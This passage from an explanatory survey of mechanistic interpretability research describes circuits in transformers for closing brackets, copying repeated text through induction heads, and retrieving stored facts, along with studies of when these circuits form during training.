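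1. The vector of the token `[` writes to three channels of the residual stream, which serve as bracket detectors.
2. A head in layer 2 attends almost equally to every token so far, so its output is the average of the detector over the context. The head writes this average to a channel that stands for depth.
3. A head in layer 4 uses the depth channel as its query. It also has an attention sink, a fixed term in the softmax that absorbs attention when no token scores highly. A large depth value overcomes the sink, and the head then promotes `]]`. A small one leaves nearly all the attention on the sink, and the model outputs `]`.

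An average depends on the length of the text as well as the count. The table uses an invented threshold of 0.075 to show when the method fails.

| Context | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` |
| Nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` (wrong) |
| Flat list after a stray bracket | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` (wrong) |

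Gao and colleagues found both errors in the real model. Putting unmatched opening brackets in a comment before a flat list made the model output `]]`, and a very long nested list made it output `]`. The failures on long lists closely followed the depth channel's activity. They also occurred in ordinary transformers of similar ability, so they don't come from sparsity alone.

These predictions are stronger evidence than the ablations. The team found the circuit on short, well-formed lists and used it to predict which unfamiliar inputs would make the full, unablated network fail. A wrong account of the circuit would be unlikely to predict both failures correctly. The failures also show that a model can have a procedure that generalizes to new lists but is not the correct algorithm.

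The bracket circuit is less tidy than the one for strings. Its simplified form has 7 nodes and 4 edges, but another 283 edges connect its channels to the rest of the network. The string-closing components have only 41 edges in total, of which the circuit uses 9. To simplify the bracket circuit, the team left out 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, along with another 1,217 edges, and rescaled other parts to compensate. They justified this by showing that the omitted parts mostly amplify a signal already present. For instance, replacing layer 3's contribution to the depth channel with a multiple of layer 2's raised the loss on ordinary text by 0.0007 nats per token, while removing layer 3's contribution raised it by 0.004.

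### The cost of sparsity

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary models of the same ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers quickly, and scattered zeros don't speed this up much. Gao and colleagues don't expect such models ever to be as efficient as ordinary ones.

At a given total size, setting more weights to zero makes circuits smaller but raises the overall loss. Making the model wider while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both circuit size and loss, but the team struggled to keep circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training for longer lowered the loss but generally made the circuits larger, which suggests that the small circuits in these models are not simply what remains once learning is complete.

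### What single weights do

A circuit shows what a weight does for one task, but the same weight may do other things in other tasks. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) therefore asked whether a short rule could predict where a weight matters across all kinds of text.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded the passages where the model's predictions changed most. A language model then read those passages and wrote up to 100 candidate rules as small Python functions, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`". To test a rule, the researchers switched the weight back on only where the rule applied and measured how much of the lost performance returned. If zeroing the weight raises the loss by 0.0004 nats and switching it back on where the rule applies removes 0.0003 of that increase, the rule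 has a recovery of 75%. They also ran the reverse test, switching the weight on everywhere except where the rule applied. A rule counts as good if it recovers at least 75% in the first test and at most 25% in the second, and applies to no more than half of all positions.

| Model | Pass on the same text | Pass on new text | Pass reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-sparse, Python (Gao and colleagues) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
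| Weight-sparse, stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary, stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Ordinary, Pythia 70M | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The percentages cover only nonzero weights. The last column is the most informative because a rule can fit one sample of text by luck, which explains nearly all the apparent successes in the ordinary models. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. Changing the language model that wrote the rules shifted the pass rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the ranking of the tested models.

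One weight in the string-closing circuit lowers the probability of a closing quote while the string is still open. Rules that could use only the current token scored at best −0.98 on this weight, far below the passing score of 0.75. Rules that could also check the eight preceding tokens reached 0.83. This makes sense, because a quotation mark on its own could be either an opening or a closing one.

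Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim's method shows when a weight matters but not what it computes, so even a reliable rule is only a partial explanation. Their Python rules also can't easily express conditions like "inside a string that opened 50 tokens ago", so some weights that failed the test may still have a clear function over longer distances.

### Ending a sentence and storing information at its end

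A full stop has no opening mark to match. Its placement depends on whether the sentence is grammatically complete, which is harder to define than whether a bracket is open. There is also less evidence on how models predict full stops.

Python has a simpler version of the problem, because a line that begins with `while` or `if` has to end in a colon. In another sparse model, Gao and colleagues found a channel that is strongly negative throughout such lines. It carries information from the start of the line to the point where the model predicts how the line ends.

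For English text, *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (Marcílio-Jr and Eler, 2026) catalogued 36,864 features in SmolLM2, a small open model. One responded to full stops and ellipses at the ends of sentences, and another to a wider range of sentence boundaries. A language model wrote these descriptions from the passages where each feature was most active, without any test of what the features do. A feature that is active on a full stop responds to punctuation already in the text, so it may play no part in deciding where a full stop goes.

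A model can also use punctuation already in the text to store information about the preceding sentence. Later positions can then attend to the full stop instead of to every word. Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) tested this in GPT-2 small, a DeepSeek model and a Gemma model in *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*. They first fine-tuned all three on short logic puzzles such as "Harry is tall. Tall people are round. Is Harry round?", where the answer could be true, false or unknown.

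The team set the residual stream to zero, one layer at a time, at every position except the full stops and the question mark. In GPT-2, accuracy stayed high when they did this at any one of layers 7 to 11, so the punctuation positions contained everything needed for the answer. When they zeroed only the punctuation, accuracy collapsed. Punctuation was necessary and sufficient in five of GPT-2's 12 layers, but in only one of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's.

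The question mark, the last token of the puzzle, accounts for much of the GPT-2 result. Keeping only that token was enough in layer 4 and in the last five layers. If the model reads its answer from the last position, almost any token there would become important by the late layers, punctuation or not.

Swapping the model's internal activity between texts gives better evidence about full stops. Chauhan and colleagues ran each model on a text starting "Dave is nice." but replaced the activity at the first full stop with that from a text starting "Ben is purple." They then asked whether Ben was purple. GPT-2's answers matched the swapped-in activity most often when the swap was made at layer 4. In DeepSeek, the rate jumped from about 20% to about 60% at layer 4 and then fell back. At around the same layer in both models, swapping the activity at the words of the sentence stopped having much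 effect. This pattern fits information moving from the words to the full stop. In Gemma, swapping the activity at the full stop had almost no effect.

Predicting the next token therefore doesn't require a model to store information at full stops, though some models do. The three models differ in size, data and architecture, so the comparison can't show why Gemma doesn't. It also can't show how much of the behaviour came from pretraining, because all three models had been fine-tuned on the puzzles.

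### A bracket circuit across the Pythia checkpoints

Researchers understand the finished circuits for punctuation much better than they understand how these circuits form. The sparse models are a poor guide to how circuits form in ordinary models, because they start training with all their weights and lose most of them over roughly the first half of the run, while their circuits are forming.

In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, Ji, Wang and Sun (2026) followed a bracket circuit across all 154 checkpoints of an ordinary model, the one-billion-parameter Pythia. They gave the model strings of nested brackets with two or four bracket types and measured how often its most probable next token was the correct closing bracket.

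The model improved gradually and never mastered the task. With four bracket types, its final accuracy was 59.5%. Opening brackets made up 77% of the wrong answers, and another opening bracket was usually also allowed, so most errors were not confusions between types. When Ji and colleagues compared only the four closing brackets, the model ranked the correct one first 86% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

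The circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads and MLPs. Components in the first layer identify each bracket, and MLPs and heads in the next five layers update a record of which brackets are open. Five later heads read the required bracket type, an MLP converts it into a particular closing bracket, and the last three MLPs adjust the final prediction. Unlike the averaging circuit in the sparse model, this circuit tracks bracket types as well as depth, much as a stack does.

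To test whether the model uses its record of the stack, the team removed the residual stream directions that represent the stack from the output of the components that write it. Accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4% to 14.8%. Removing the same number of random directions left accuracy between 58.4% and 62.6%. The model therefore uses this record, which a classifier trained on its activations could not have shown.

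With two bracket types, a linear regression explained 86% of the variance in the current depth even before training, because a head with random weights attends about equally to all earlier tokens. Its output therefore reflects the proportions of opening and closing brackets, and the depth is the difference between the two counts. For the distance to the most recent unmatched opening bracket, the regression explained only 3% of the variance before training and 68% at the end.

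Random weights already provide the averaging used to track nesting depth, so training may mainly have had to teach later components to use it. Finding the matching bracket, however, requires attention to one particular earlier position, which random weights don't provide.

Ji and colleagues also estimated how many independent changes to each component's weights would noticeably alter the model's predictions. In most of the network, this number tended to rise and fall with the component's importance to the task, with a correlation of 0.47, but in the circuit's own components the correlation was only 0.09. They conclude that these components became more important mainly by strengthening connections that already mattered, not by bringing new ones into use.

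This evidence comes from one model on an artificial task. The strings contained only brackets, whereas real code has names, numbers and comments between them. Ji and colleagues did not identify the circuit in natural text, so the Pythia model may close brackets in real programs partly by other means.

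## Circuits for copying repeated text

To close a bracket, a model has to find an earlier token of a known kind, but when it copies repeated text, the token could be anything. For example, once an article has mentioned a "Ms Okafor", "Okafor" is a good guess after the next "Ms", even if the name was rare or absent in the training data.

Elhage and colleagues traced this kind of copying to induction heads in a two-layer model. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) went further in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, arguing that these heads may be the main mechanism of in-context learning in transformers of every size. In-context learning is the improvement in prediction that comes from earlier text in the same input. The evidence that induction heads exist and copy text is strong, but the claim that they are the main mechanism of in-context learning has held up less well.

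### How two heads copy a name

Suppose a model reads "Ms Okafor paid. Later Ms", where each word and the full stop is one token. Copying "Okafor" as the next token takes two attention heads. A previous-token head in an earlier layer marks each position with the token before it, and an induction head in a later layer uses these marks to select which position to attend to.

| Position | Token | Mark from the previous-token head | Induction head's attention from position 6 |
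|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ms | none | low |
| 2 | Okafor | after "Ms" | high |
| 3 | paid | after "Okafor" | low |
| 4 | . | after "paid" | low |
| 5 | Later | after the full stop | low |
| 6 | Ms | after "Later" | low |

At position 2, the previous-token head attends to position 1 and writes the identity of its token, "Ms", into the residual stream. Position 2 then carries both its own token, "Okafor", and the token before it, "Ms". At position 6, the induction head forms its query from the current token, "Ms". Its keys come from the previous-token information, so the query matches position 2. The head attends there and copies "Okafor", raising that token's score.

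The mark has to stay separate from the token. If "after Ms" were represented the same way as "Ms" in the stream, the query would also match position 1, and the head would promote "Ms" instead of the name.

A model with one attention layer can't do this, because a head's attention score depends only on what the residual stream contains at the two positions involved. Without an earlier head, the stream at position 2 contains nothing about "Ms", so a query for "Ms" can't match there.

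Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reported a test of this account in a comment published with the study by Olsson and colleagues. In two-layer models without MLPs, his team replaced each head's attention with an idealised version and measured how much of the performance lost by ablating the head this recovered. For the previous-token head, attending to exactly the previous token recovered 99%. For the induction head, attending only to exact matches and to the first token recovered about 65%, and also matching on the last two tokens raised this to about 75%. The description of the previous-token head is therefore nearly complete, but these matching rules leave about a quarter of the induction head's effect unexplained.

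Some models seem to copy in another way. In GPT-2, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of an earlier head that attends from the second "Ms" to the first and copies its position. The induction head then shifts that position forward by one and attends to the token there.

*When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (Xu, 2026) describes a related case in OLMoE, an open model with one billion active parameters. One of its heads attends to earlier copies of the current token and never behaves like an induction head. Removing this head lowered accuracy on a copying test by 3.2 percentage points, compared with about 0.5 points for random heads in the same layer. Accuracy was only about 4 to 5% before any heads were removed, so the model depended heavily on this head but was not good at the task.

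### The prefix-matching score

To find induction heads in a large model, researchers feed it a sequence of n random tokens and then repeat the sequence. At each position in the second copy, an induction head should attend to the token that followed the current one last time, which is n − 1 positions back. The prefix-matching score is the average attention a head gives to these positions:

score = (1/n) × Σ a(i, i − n + 1), for i from n + 1 to 2n

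Here a(i, j) is the attention from position i to position j. In the sequence x y z x y z, the correct targets for the last three positions are positions 2, 3 and 4. A head that gives them attention of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 scores 0.8. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider, 2025) used a test with 50 random tokens, on which a head that divided its attention evenly among all the tokens so far would score about 0.014.

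In ordinary text, a head could pass this test by attending to "Okafor" after "Ms" simply because names tend to follow titles.

The score measures where a head attends but not what it does with the information. Olsson and colleagues therefore also required an induction head to raise the model's output score for the token it attends to. Using this definition, Tom Lieberum found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo, two families of public models.

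### The phase change of 2022

Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers with up to 40 layers and 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning as the average loss on the 50th token of a passage minus the average loss on the 500th. A model that uses context well should predict the later token better.

This difference was below 0.15 nats early in training. It rose to about 0.4 nats between 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens and then stayed there. A difference of 0.4 nats means the model typically gave the 500th token about 1.5 times the probability it gave the 50th. At 0.15 nats, the ratio is 1.16.

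Induction heads appeared in the same window, and so did a bump in the loss curve. The loss normally falls more and more slowly during training, but here it briefly fell faster. One-layer models had no bump and no induction heads, and they never developed much in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues called the transition a phase change. It also shows up in geometric measures of a model's weights.

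Changes in individual predictions also fit this explanation. In the opening paragraph of a *Harry Potter* novel, models became much better during this window at completing "The Dursleys", which occurs several times. They became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs", because "Dursley" had followed both earlier uses of "Mrs". Copying would cause this error, but a general improvement in language ability would not.

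Several details of the experiments weaken the evidence from shared timing. The larger models had only 14 or 15 checkpoints, each saved after twice as many steps as the one before. The window is about as long as one of the gaps between these checkpoints, so they can't show how sudden the change was. The small models had 200 evenly spaced checkpoints, which show the change much more clearly, but their learning rate was still rising until 1.5 billion tokens, around the time the phase change began. All models trained on the same dataset also saw the text in the same order, which could have made their timing more alike.

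The most serious alternative explanation is that several circuits formed together. Induction heads are only one way for a later head to use an earlier head's output. If other combinations developed during the same period, they could have produced part of the improvement. Olsson and colleagues thought this most plausible in large models, which have more heads.

### Changing the architecture and removing heads

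To go beyond timing, the team made induction heads easier to build. They let each head mix the key at every position with the key at the position before:

new key at position j = s × key at j + (1 − s) × key at j − 1

Training sets s, a number between 0 and 1, separately for each head. If s is close to 0, "Okafor" has the key that "Ms" would normally have, so a single head can copy repeated text by itself. With these "smeared keys", one-layer models developed the in-context learning they otherwise lacked, and two-layer models developed it earlier.

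However, smeared keys would help any head that needs to know which token came before another, so this intervention is not specific to induction heads. The team presented results only for one- and two-layer models.

They also ran more than 50,000 ablations, removing one head at a time at each checkpoint of the small models. In models without MLPs, induction heads seemed to account for almost all in-context learning from the start of the phase change to the end of training. Removing these heads also reduced in-context learning in small models with MLPs, but the team thought the evidence only suggested that they were the main mechanism.

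Removing most other heads increased the measured in-context learning. Olsson and colleagues think this happens because damaging the model's ordinary predictions leaves more tokens that copying can help predict. The measure is a difference between two losses, so it can go up even when the model gets worse.

The team did no ablations on the large models because of the cost. Their own grading of the evidence reflects this:

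| Claim | Small models without MLPs | Small models with MLPs | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Induction heads produce some in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| Induction heads produce most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

They also thought the evidence for the claim was stronger for the phase change than for the end of training. Other mechanisms could take over later without changing the total amount of in-context learning, and in some artificial tasks in-context learning eventually fades.

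### What has to form first

A model has to learn three things to form an induction circuit. The previous-token head has to record at each position which token came before, the induction head's queries have to match that record, and the induction head has to copy the token it attends to. None of these helps much with copying until the other two work.

This delays learning because the gradient for each head's strength scales with the other head's strength. If the previous-token head writes its mark with strength a and the induction head responds to it with strength b, the mark adds a × b to the attention score of the correct position. When both are 0.1, the mark adds 0.01, and doubling either strength adds only another 0.01. When both are 2, the mark adds 4, and doubling either adds another 4. Learning therefore starts slowly and speeds up as both strengths grow.

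In Singh and colleagues' clamping experiments in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a part learned smoothly when the others were already in place, which supports this picture. At least in their toy model, much of the delay in ordinary training therefore seems to come from each part being held up until the others form.

The circuit can also exist before the model's answers show it. Aoyama and colleagues found that prefix matching and copying improved slightly earlier than the model's accuracy on repeated random tokens. A head can lift the correct token from last place to second place out of 50,257 without changing the accuracy. Aoyama and colleagues note that this order agrees with the results of *The mechanistic basis of data dependence and abrupt learning in an in-context classification task* (Reddy, 2024), which studied an artificial classification task.

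### Predicting the date

Reported dates for the appearance of induction heads range from 64 million to several billion tokens. Aoyama and colleagues showed that much of this variation comes from two settings that researchers choose before training: the number of sequences in each batch, B, and the length of each sequence in tokens, C. They trained GPT-2-style models with 50 million to 350 million parameters on up to a billion tokens of web text, and added six Pythia models. From 35 models in total, they fitted this law:

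tokens at onset = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

For Pythia, B is 1,024 and C is 2,048. The three factors are about 574,000, 78.8 and 18.1, which gives 0.82 billion tokens. Pythia reaches that count around step 390, between the checkpoints saved at steps 256 and 512. With 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the law gives 46 million tokens, about 18 times fewer.

Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps before the onset by about 23% but increases the number of tokens by about 55%. Each extra sequence makes the gradient more reliable, but one step on twice as much text advances training less than two steps at the original batch size.

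Model size had no detectable effect on when the copying circuits formed. For the largest models, this result depends on Pythia, whose early checkpoints are far enough apart to hide moderate differences.

The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but this overstates the law's accuracy. Both counts include the batch size multiplied by the context length, so they would correlate even if every model needed the same number of steps. A fairer test is to predict the number of steps for models left out of the fit. In that test, the law explained 77 to 93% of the variation, depending on which models were left out.

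Studies define onset differently, so their dates are hard to compare. Aoyama and colleagues fitted three straight lines to the prefix-matching score of the best head during training and took the first bend as the onset, so their date marks the start of the rise. Xu counted the heads whose attention to the correct token was at least 50 times their average attention to other tokens.

| Source | Models | Tokens (billions) | What the date marks |
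|---|---|---|---|
| Aoyama and colleagues | Pythia, from the law | 0.82 | The best head starts to improve |
| Olsson and colleagues | 1 to 6 layers | 1–3 | In-context learning rises, except with one layer |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | 2.1 | A strong head is present at a checkpoint |
| Olsson and colleagues | 4 to 40 layers | 2.5–5 | In-context learning rises |
| Xu | Pythia 1B | 6.3 | At least three heads have a ratio of 50 or more |

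For Pythia, these dates are compatible. The head that eventually became strongest had a ratio of only 3.9 at 1.07 billion tokens, but at 2.1 billion tokens the best head in the model had a ratio of 125. The later date of 6.3 billion tokens comes from a stricter definition and a gap in the main series of checkpoints, which has none between 1.07 and 6.3 billion tokens.

The law is less accurate for Olsson and colleagues' models, which trained on about a million tokens per step, or about 128 sequences of 8,192 tokens. It predicts onset at about 0.37 billion tokens, well before the observed rise. One possible reason is that the learning rate took 1.5 billion tokens to reach its full value in the small models but only about 10 million in the runs by Aoyama and colleagues. Another is that the law came from models with contexts of at most 2,048 tokens. Aoyama and colleagues warn that very long contexts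 may delay induction heads by adding more wrong positions to attend to.

### Repetition in the training data

Induction heads lower the loss only if the training text repeats itself within a passage. When Aoyama and colleagues trained models on passages of 4, 8 or 16 tokens, no head did better than chance at prefix matching. More than 95% of these passages contained no repeated word pair, so there was almost nothing to copy.

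The team then selected real passages to control how many contained a repeated pair, while keeping the batch size and context length the same. With more repetition, the heads formed faster and ended up stronger, but they did not start forming significantly earlier or later. When only 30% of the passages contained a repeat, the heads did not form. The amount of text per step therefore seems to determine when the heads start to form, while repetition determines whether they form and how fast.

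Two quantities describe this repetition more exactly. Frequency is the share of tokens that have already occurred in the passage. Reliability is the share of these repeated tokens that are followed by the same token as before. In "the cat saw the dog. the cat saw it", four of the ten tokens are repeats (the second and third "the", the second "cat" and the second "saw"), so the frequency is 0.4. Two of these four, the third "the" and the second "cat", are followed by the same token as before, so the reliability is 0.5.

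Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on artificial text with different combinations of the two. They drew the word pairs from statistics of real text and imposed the chosen frequency and reliability on the second half of each passage. Induction heads formed when the reliability was above roughly this value:

reliability = 0.156 × frequency^−0.378

At a frequency of 0.5, the boundary is at a reliability of about 0.20, and at a frequency of 0.1 it is at about 0.37. Reliability matters more than frequency. Text with a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.9 produced induction heads. Text with a frequency of 0.9 and a reliability of 0.1, where copying would be wrong nine times out of ten, contains as many repeated pairs but did not produce induction heads.

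The boundary doesn't apply directly to real text. In the web text the team used, passages of 64 tokens have an average frequency of 0.17 and an average reliability of 0.07. These averages are far below the boundary, yet induction heads formed in models trained on these passages. The artificial text applied the same repetition rate to every word, but repetition in real text is uneven, so the passages and words that repeat most may provide enough of a signal.

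The team then tested fully artificial languages, in which they could also control whether one word affects the next, whether words fall into categories and whether a few words are much more common than the rest. With a frequency of 0.1 and a reliability of 0.3, near the boundary, only the language with all three properties, all of which natural language has, produced induction heads. Categories and word frequencies stopped mattering when there was much more repetition. Even then, heads in languages where words had no effect on each other had low prefix-matching scores. Some of these heads still promoted the correct token, and the team could not explain why.

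### Counting pairs within the input

Copying what followed a token last time works poorly when that token has had several different successors. Edelman, Tsilivis and colleagues (2024) studied this case in *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* using Markov chains, sequences in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Their sequences had between two and eight symbols. According to Aoyama and colleagues, Edelman's team kept replacing the probabilities that linked one symbol to the next, so a model couldn't memorise them and had to estimate them from its input.

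The models first gave every symbol the same probability, then used the frequency of each symbol in the input, and finally used counts of adjacent pairs. For the input A B A C A B A, a model that uses frequencies gives A a probability of 4/7, B 2/7 and C 1/7 of coming next. A model that uses pairs gives B 2/3 and C 1/3, because the last symbol is A, and earlier in the input A was followed by B twice and by C once.

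An induction head can produce the second estimate without a separate counter. Three positions carry the mark "after A", and they hold B, C and B. If the head attends equally to all three, the average of what it copies is two-thirds B and one-third C. Edelman and colleagues showed that this kind of head can make the best predictions possible from pairs in the input.

The order is the same as in ordinary pretraining, where models learn word frequencies before word pairs. But pretraining stores the average statistics of all the training text in the weights, while these heads calculate new statistics for every input.

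### Attention sinks develop on a different schedule

Most heads in a trained language model put a large part of their attention on the first token of the text, whatever it is, which is much less informative than copying. That token acts as an attention sink, like the fixed term in the sparse model's bracket circuit.

Xu compared how sinks and induction heads develop in Pythia 1B and two newer open models, OLMo 1B and OLMoE. Each model had a single training run.

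| Model | Three or more induction heads (billions of tokens) | Half of all heads are sinks (billions of tokens) |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 6 | 300 |
| OLMo 1B | 23 | 264 |
| OLMoE | 20 | 419 |

The first column gives upper limits because the tested checkpoints were far apart. OLMoE's earliest public checkpoint, for example, is at 20 billion tokens, so its induction heads may have formed much earlier.

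The comparison is also uneven because the threshold for induction heads, three heads, is much lower than the threshold for sinks, half of all heads. In Pythia, 11% of heads were already sinks at the first tested checkpoint with three induction heads, so sinks and induction heads may have started to develop at about the same time. The two are more clearly separated in OLMo, where only 7% of heads were sinks at 117 billion tokens, long after induction heads had formed, and 70% were sinks at the next tested checkpoint, at 264 billion.

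OLMo and OLMoE trained on the same kind of data, but sinks spread gradually in OLMoE. Xu attributes the difference to architecture, because OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only some of its MLP weights. Each model was trained only once, so chance differences between runs could also have contributed. In all three models, the first two layers never developed sinks.

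### How much in-context learning induction heads explain

Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads in large models also copy more loosely, with queries that match similar tokens as well as identical ones. They found examples in their 13-billion-parameter model, including a head that helped with translation by attending to the word in an earlier English, French or German sentence that corresponded to the next word.

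The team tested another head on lines such as a month followed by an animal, or a colour followed by a fruit, each labelled with a number for its category. At "January bird", the head attended mainly to "April fish", which is in the same category, rather than to "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65% of its attention went to the correct positions. Both heads also attended to the correct tokens in repeated random text, so they were induction heads by the team's definition. The team picked these examples by hand and rated them only as evidence that the idea is plausible.

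The team's measure of in-context learning is a bigger problem for the general claim. After the phase change, the difference in loss between the 50th and 500th tokens was about 0.4 nats in both a two-layer model and the 13-billion-parameter model. The large model had gained most of its advantage within the first ten tokens. Since the measure gives both models the same value, it must miss much of what makes large models better at using context.

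Many researchers use "in-context learning" for something narrower, the ability to learn a task from a few examples. Given "Peru: Lima, Kenya: Nairobi, Norway:", a capable model outputs "Oslo". Because the prompt contains no earlier "Norway" to match and no "Oslo" to copy, the model has to infer that the task is to name capitals and then retrieve the right one.

According to Aoyama and colleagues' summary, Yin and Steinhardt's *Which attention heads matter for in-context learning?* (2025) attributes in-context learning from a few examples to function-vector heads rather than induction heads. A function vector is a vector inside the model that represents the task, such as "name the capital". This finding doesn't contradict Olsson and colleagues' ablations, which measured the loss on later tokens in small models, but it is evidence against extending their conclusion to few-shot tasks in large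 ones.

In *In-Context Meta Learning Induces Multi-Phase Circuit Emergence*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) studied how a model might learn to infer a task. They trained a small transformer with two attention layers on inputs of four labelled items and a fifth to label. Each of the three tasks assigned different labels to the same 64 kinds of item. The fifth item never appeared among the first four, so the model could not copy its label.

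Accuracy rose in three stages, each with its own attention pattern:

1. At 30 to 40%, both layers attended only to the fifth item. The model had memorised the labels for each task but had to guess which task applied.
2. At about 75%, the first layer also attended to the labels in the examples, without using which item each label belonged to.
3. At 100%, the first layer combined each label with the item before it, and the second layer used these pairs to identify the task.

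The second stage works by elimination. In a simpler version with two tasks and eight items, each task gives every item a different label. If the label that the wrong task would give to the fifth item appears among the four examples, it belongs to another item, so the model can rule it out. This happens 4 times out of 7, and otherwise the model guesses between two labels, so its accuracy should be 4/7 + (3/7 × 1/2), or about 79%. When Minegishi and colleagues restricted the attention pattern to this second stage, the trained models came very close to the predicted values.

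This circuit still works with the labels shuffled among the examples. Minegishi and colleagues suggest that something similar could explain why large language models often do well even when the examples in their input have random labels, but they did not look for the circuit in a large model.

When there was only one task and the answer was always in the input, the model learned in a single stage and formed an ordinary induction head. *Beyond Induction Heads*, the conference version of the study, therefore argues that induction heads can explain in-context learning only when the answer is in the context. The translation head seems to be an exception, because it helps produce a word that has not yet appeared. But the head did not always raise the score of the correct translation directly, and Olsson and colleagues suspected that later layers had to process its output. The head may have found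 the word to translate while other components supplied the translation.

The two kinds of in-context learning may still share a component. In the third stage, the first layer writes information about each item into the position of the label after it, as a previous-token head does. Such a component could first become useful for copying and later help the model infer tasks, but the experiment did not test this because it used a separately trained model for each setting.

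## Circuits for retrieving stored facts

Copying works only when the answer is in the input. To complete "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" with "basketball", a model has to use a fact it stored in its weights during training. Researchers usually break such a fact into a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball).

In the standard account, attention heads form a retrieval circuit that works for many subjects, while MLPs store most of the individual facts. A model would then need to form the circuit only once but learn each fact separately. Experiments with invented people and events support this account, though newer results suggest the storage is messier.

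### One fact in a finished model

Most of the work happens at two positions, the last token of the name and the last token of the prompt.

| Step | Position | Component | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Jordan" | Early attention heads | The rest of the name, "Michael" |
| 2 | "Jordan" | Early MLPs | Attributes of the player, including basketball |
| 3 | "of" | Attention heads | The relation, which calls for a sport |
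| 4 | "of" | Later attention heads | "Basketball", taken from the position of "Jordan" |

"Jordan" is the first position where the model has read the whole name. The relation comes later in the sentence, so the residual stream at "Jordan" contains no information about which attribute the model will need. The MLPs therefore add several attributes, and a later attention head selects one.

In *Fact Finding*, Nanda, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2023) studied the first two steps in the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, using the names of 1,500 athletes who played basketball, baseball or American football. Their best guess is that early attention heads gather the tokens of a name at its last token, and early MLPs then look up the person.

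The lookup needs an MLP because many people share a first name or a surname. Suppose that Adam Jones and Will Reed play basketball, while Adam Reed and Will Jones play baseball. If each name token simply added a fixed amount to the score for basketball over baseball, each basketball player would need a positive score and each baseball player a negative one. But the two pairs of players must have the same total score because they contain the same four names. A neuron with a nonlinear function can tell the players apart. For instance, max(0, Adam + Jones − 1), where each name counts as 1 if present and 0 if not, is 1 for Adam Jones and 0 for the other three.

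This is why researchers describe MLPs as key-value memories. Leaving out constant terms, an MLP computes

output = Σ f(kᵢ · x) vᵢ

where x is the vector at the current position, f is the nonlinear function, and each neuron i has a key kᵢ and a value vᵢ. When x matches a neuron's key, the MLP adds that neuron's value to the stream. In the simplest case, one key would match "Adam Jones" and its value would promote "basketball".

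### Evidence for the route

*Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* by Meng and colleagues (2022) was an early attempt to find where a language model stores facts. They used causal tracing, which involves disturbing the input tokens and testing which internal activations restore the correct answer. Their results pointed to MLPs in the middle layers.

Causal tracing shows where important information is, but not how it reaches the end of the prompt. Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) studied this in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* by blocking attention in GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (an open model with 6 billion). For each model, they used about 1,200 facts that it completed correctly. Within a window of several layers, they prevented the last position from attending to either the subject or the rest of the prompt.

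Blocking the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other tokens lowered it by 35 to 45%, and this effect peaked in earlier layers. Information about the relation therefore reaches the last position before information about the subject, whichever comes first in the sentence.

To find out what the residual stream contained at the subject's position, Geva and colleagues multiplied it by the output matrix, as if the model were about to predict a token. They took the 50 highest-scoring tokens and measured what share appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about the subject, leaving out common words. At the last token of the subject, this share rose through the layers to nearly 50%. For "Iron Man", the top tokens included "Marvel", "Stark" and "armor".

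The original token vectors contain much less of this information. When the team averaged the vectors of a subject's tokens in GPT-2, the share was 4.1%. They also zeroed the output of MLPs or attention heads at the subject's last token, ten layers at a time, and found that early MLPs supplied most of the related words. But a related word is not always a correct attribute. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, included "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok".

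Attention heads then extracted the attribute in about 70% of the predictions. Their weights often mapped subjects to attributes, so heads store some factual knowledge as well as moving it.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023), in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, found an attention head in layer 15 of the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model that promotes stored capitals. They told the model that the capital of Poland is London and then asked for Poland's capital. When they multiplied the head's values by −0.7, the model gave the false capital from the prompt 88% of the time and the stored one 4% of the time. The negative multiplier makes the head push against the stored answer, which is a stronger intervention than removing the head. The experiment shows that this head can control the answer, but not that recall depends on it alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024)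 describes factual recall as the sum of several mechanisms.

The roles of attention and MLPs in factual recall also vary between model families. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (2025) confirmed the importance of early MLPs in GPT-style models but found that attention matters more than MLPs for recall in Qwen-based models.

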